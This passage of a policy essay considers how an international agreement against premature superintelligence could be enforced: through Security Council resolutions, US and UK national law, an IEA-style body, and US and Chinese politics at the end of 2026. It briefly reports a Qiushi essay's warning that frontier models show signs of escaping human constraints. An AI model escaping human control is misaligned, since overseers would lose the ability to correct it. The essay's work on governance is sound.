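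A resolution would also prevent easy exit. Members cannot withdraw from it, and if it has no expiry date, the Council can end it only by adopting another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. This is attractive to a government that fears its rival will leave, but a government that is unsure about the rules will not want to need its rival's consent to end them. Getting the votes would probably require an expiry date of six months or a year. The objection about states that had no part in the drafting would be stronger than for a treaty, since the resolution would bind about 180 countries without a seat on the Council.

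National law would still limit what governments could do. In the United States, a 1945 act lets the president carry out Security Council sanctions, mainly by restricting economic relations and communications with foreign countries. It was not written to halt work at an American company. Britain's United Nations Act 1946 is broader. It lets ministers carry out the Council's non-military measures by order, so a resolution could give them a power they would otherwise have to request from Parliament. But in 2010 the UK Supreme Court quashed asset-freezing orders made under the act, because the act's general words did not authorise such severe interference with people's rights.

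The five permanent members would first have to agree to a Security Council resolution, so it would work best as an addition to an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments could settle the terms and then ask the Council to extend the simpler duties, such as notification, to all countries. Both drafts give the Council a smaller role. Under Miotti's draft, parties would report suspected dangerous development to the Council, and MIRI's draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps to try before using force.

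The OECD created the IEA by a decision in 1974. That route is not available in the same form for AI, because the OECD does not include China and the Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. According to the annotations to the variant draft, the IAEA was already more than a decade old when governments gave it inspection duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and AI has no equivalent body. Governments could create a small one before any accident, with a secretariat, a contact network and agreed voting rules. After a shock, its members could add duties by decision instead of negotiating everything in thirty days.

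### The politics at the end of 2026

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 and acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. Several things have since changed, though not all in the same direction.

President Trump said in early November, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). These remarks are compatible with a hotline and a duty to notify, but hard to reconcile with a halt to private training, especially one that China did not begin on the same day.

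Congress may be more willing to act on AI. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The AI policy publication Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong legislation had become much more likely.

Chinese officials have expressed concern about AI in unusually strong terms. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned in November that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system,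 according to the news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Neither statement commits China to accept foreign inspectors or limits on training, and laws written for domestic control may not provide for either.

The usual worry about the shortcuts used in 1974 and 1986 was that a government would act without waiting for a reluctant legislature. In the United States, the president now seems more reluctant than Congress. Congress could prepare for an emergency by passing the necessary powers in advance, to take effect only if the president signs an agreement that meets stated conditions. The president could veto that bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.
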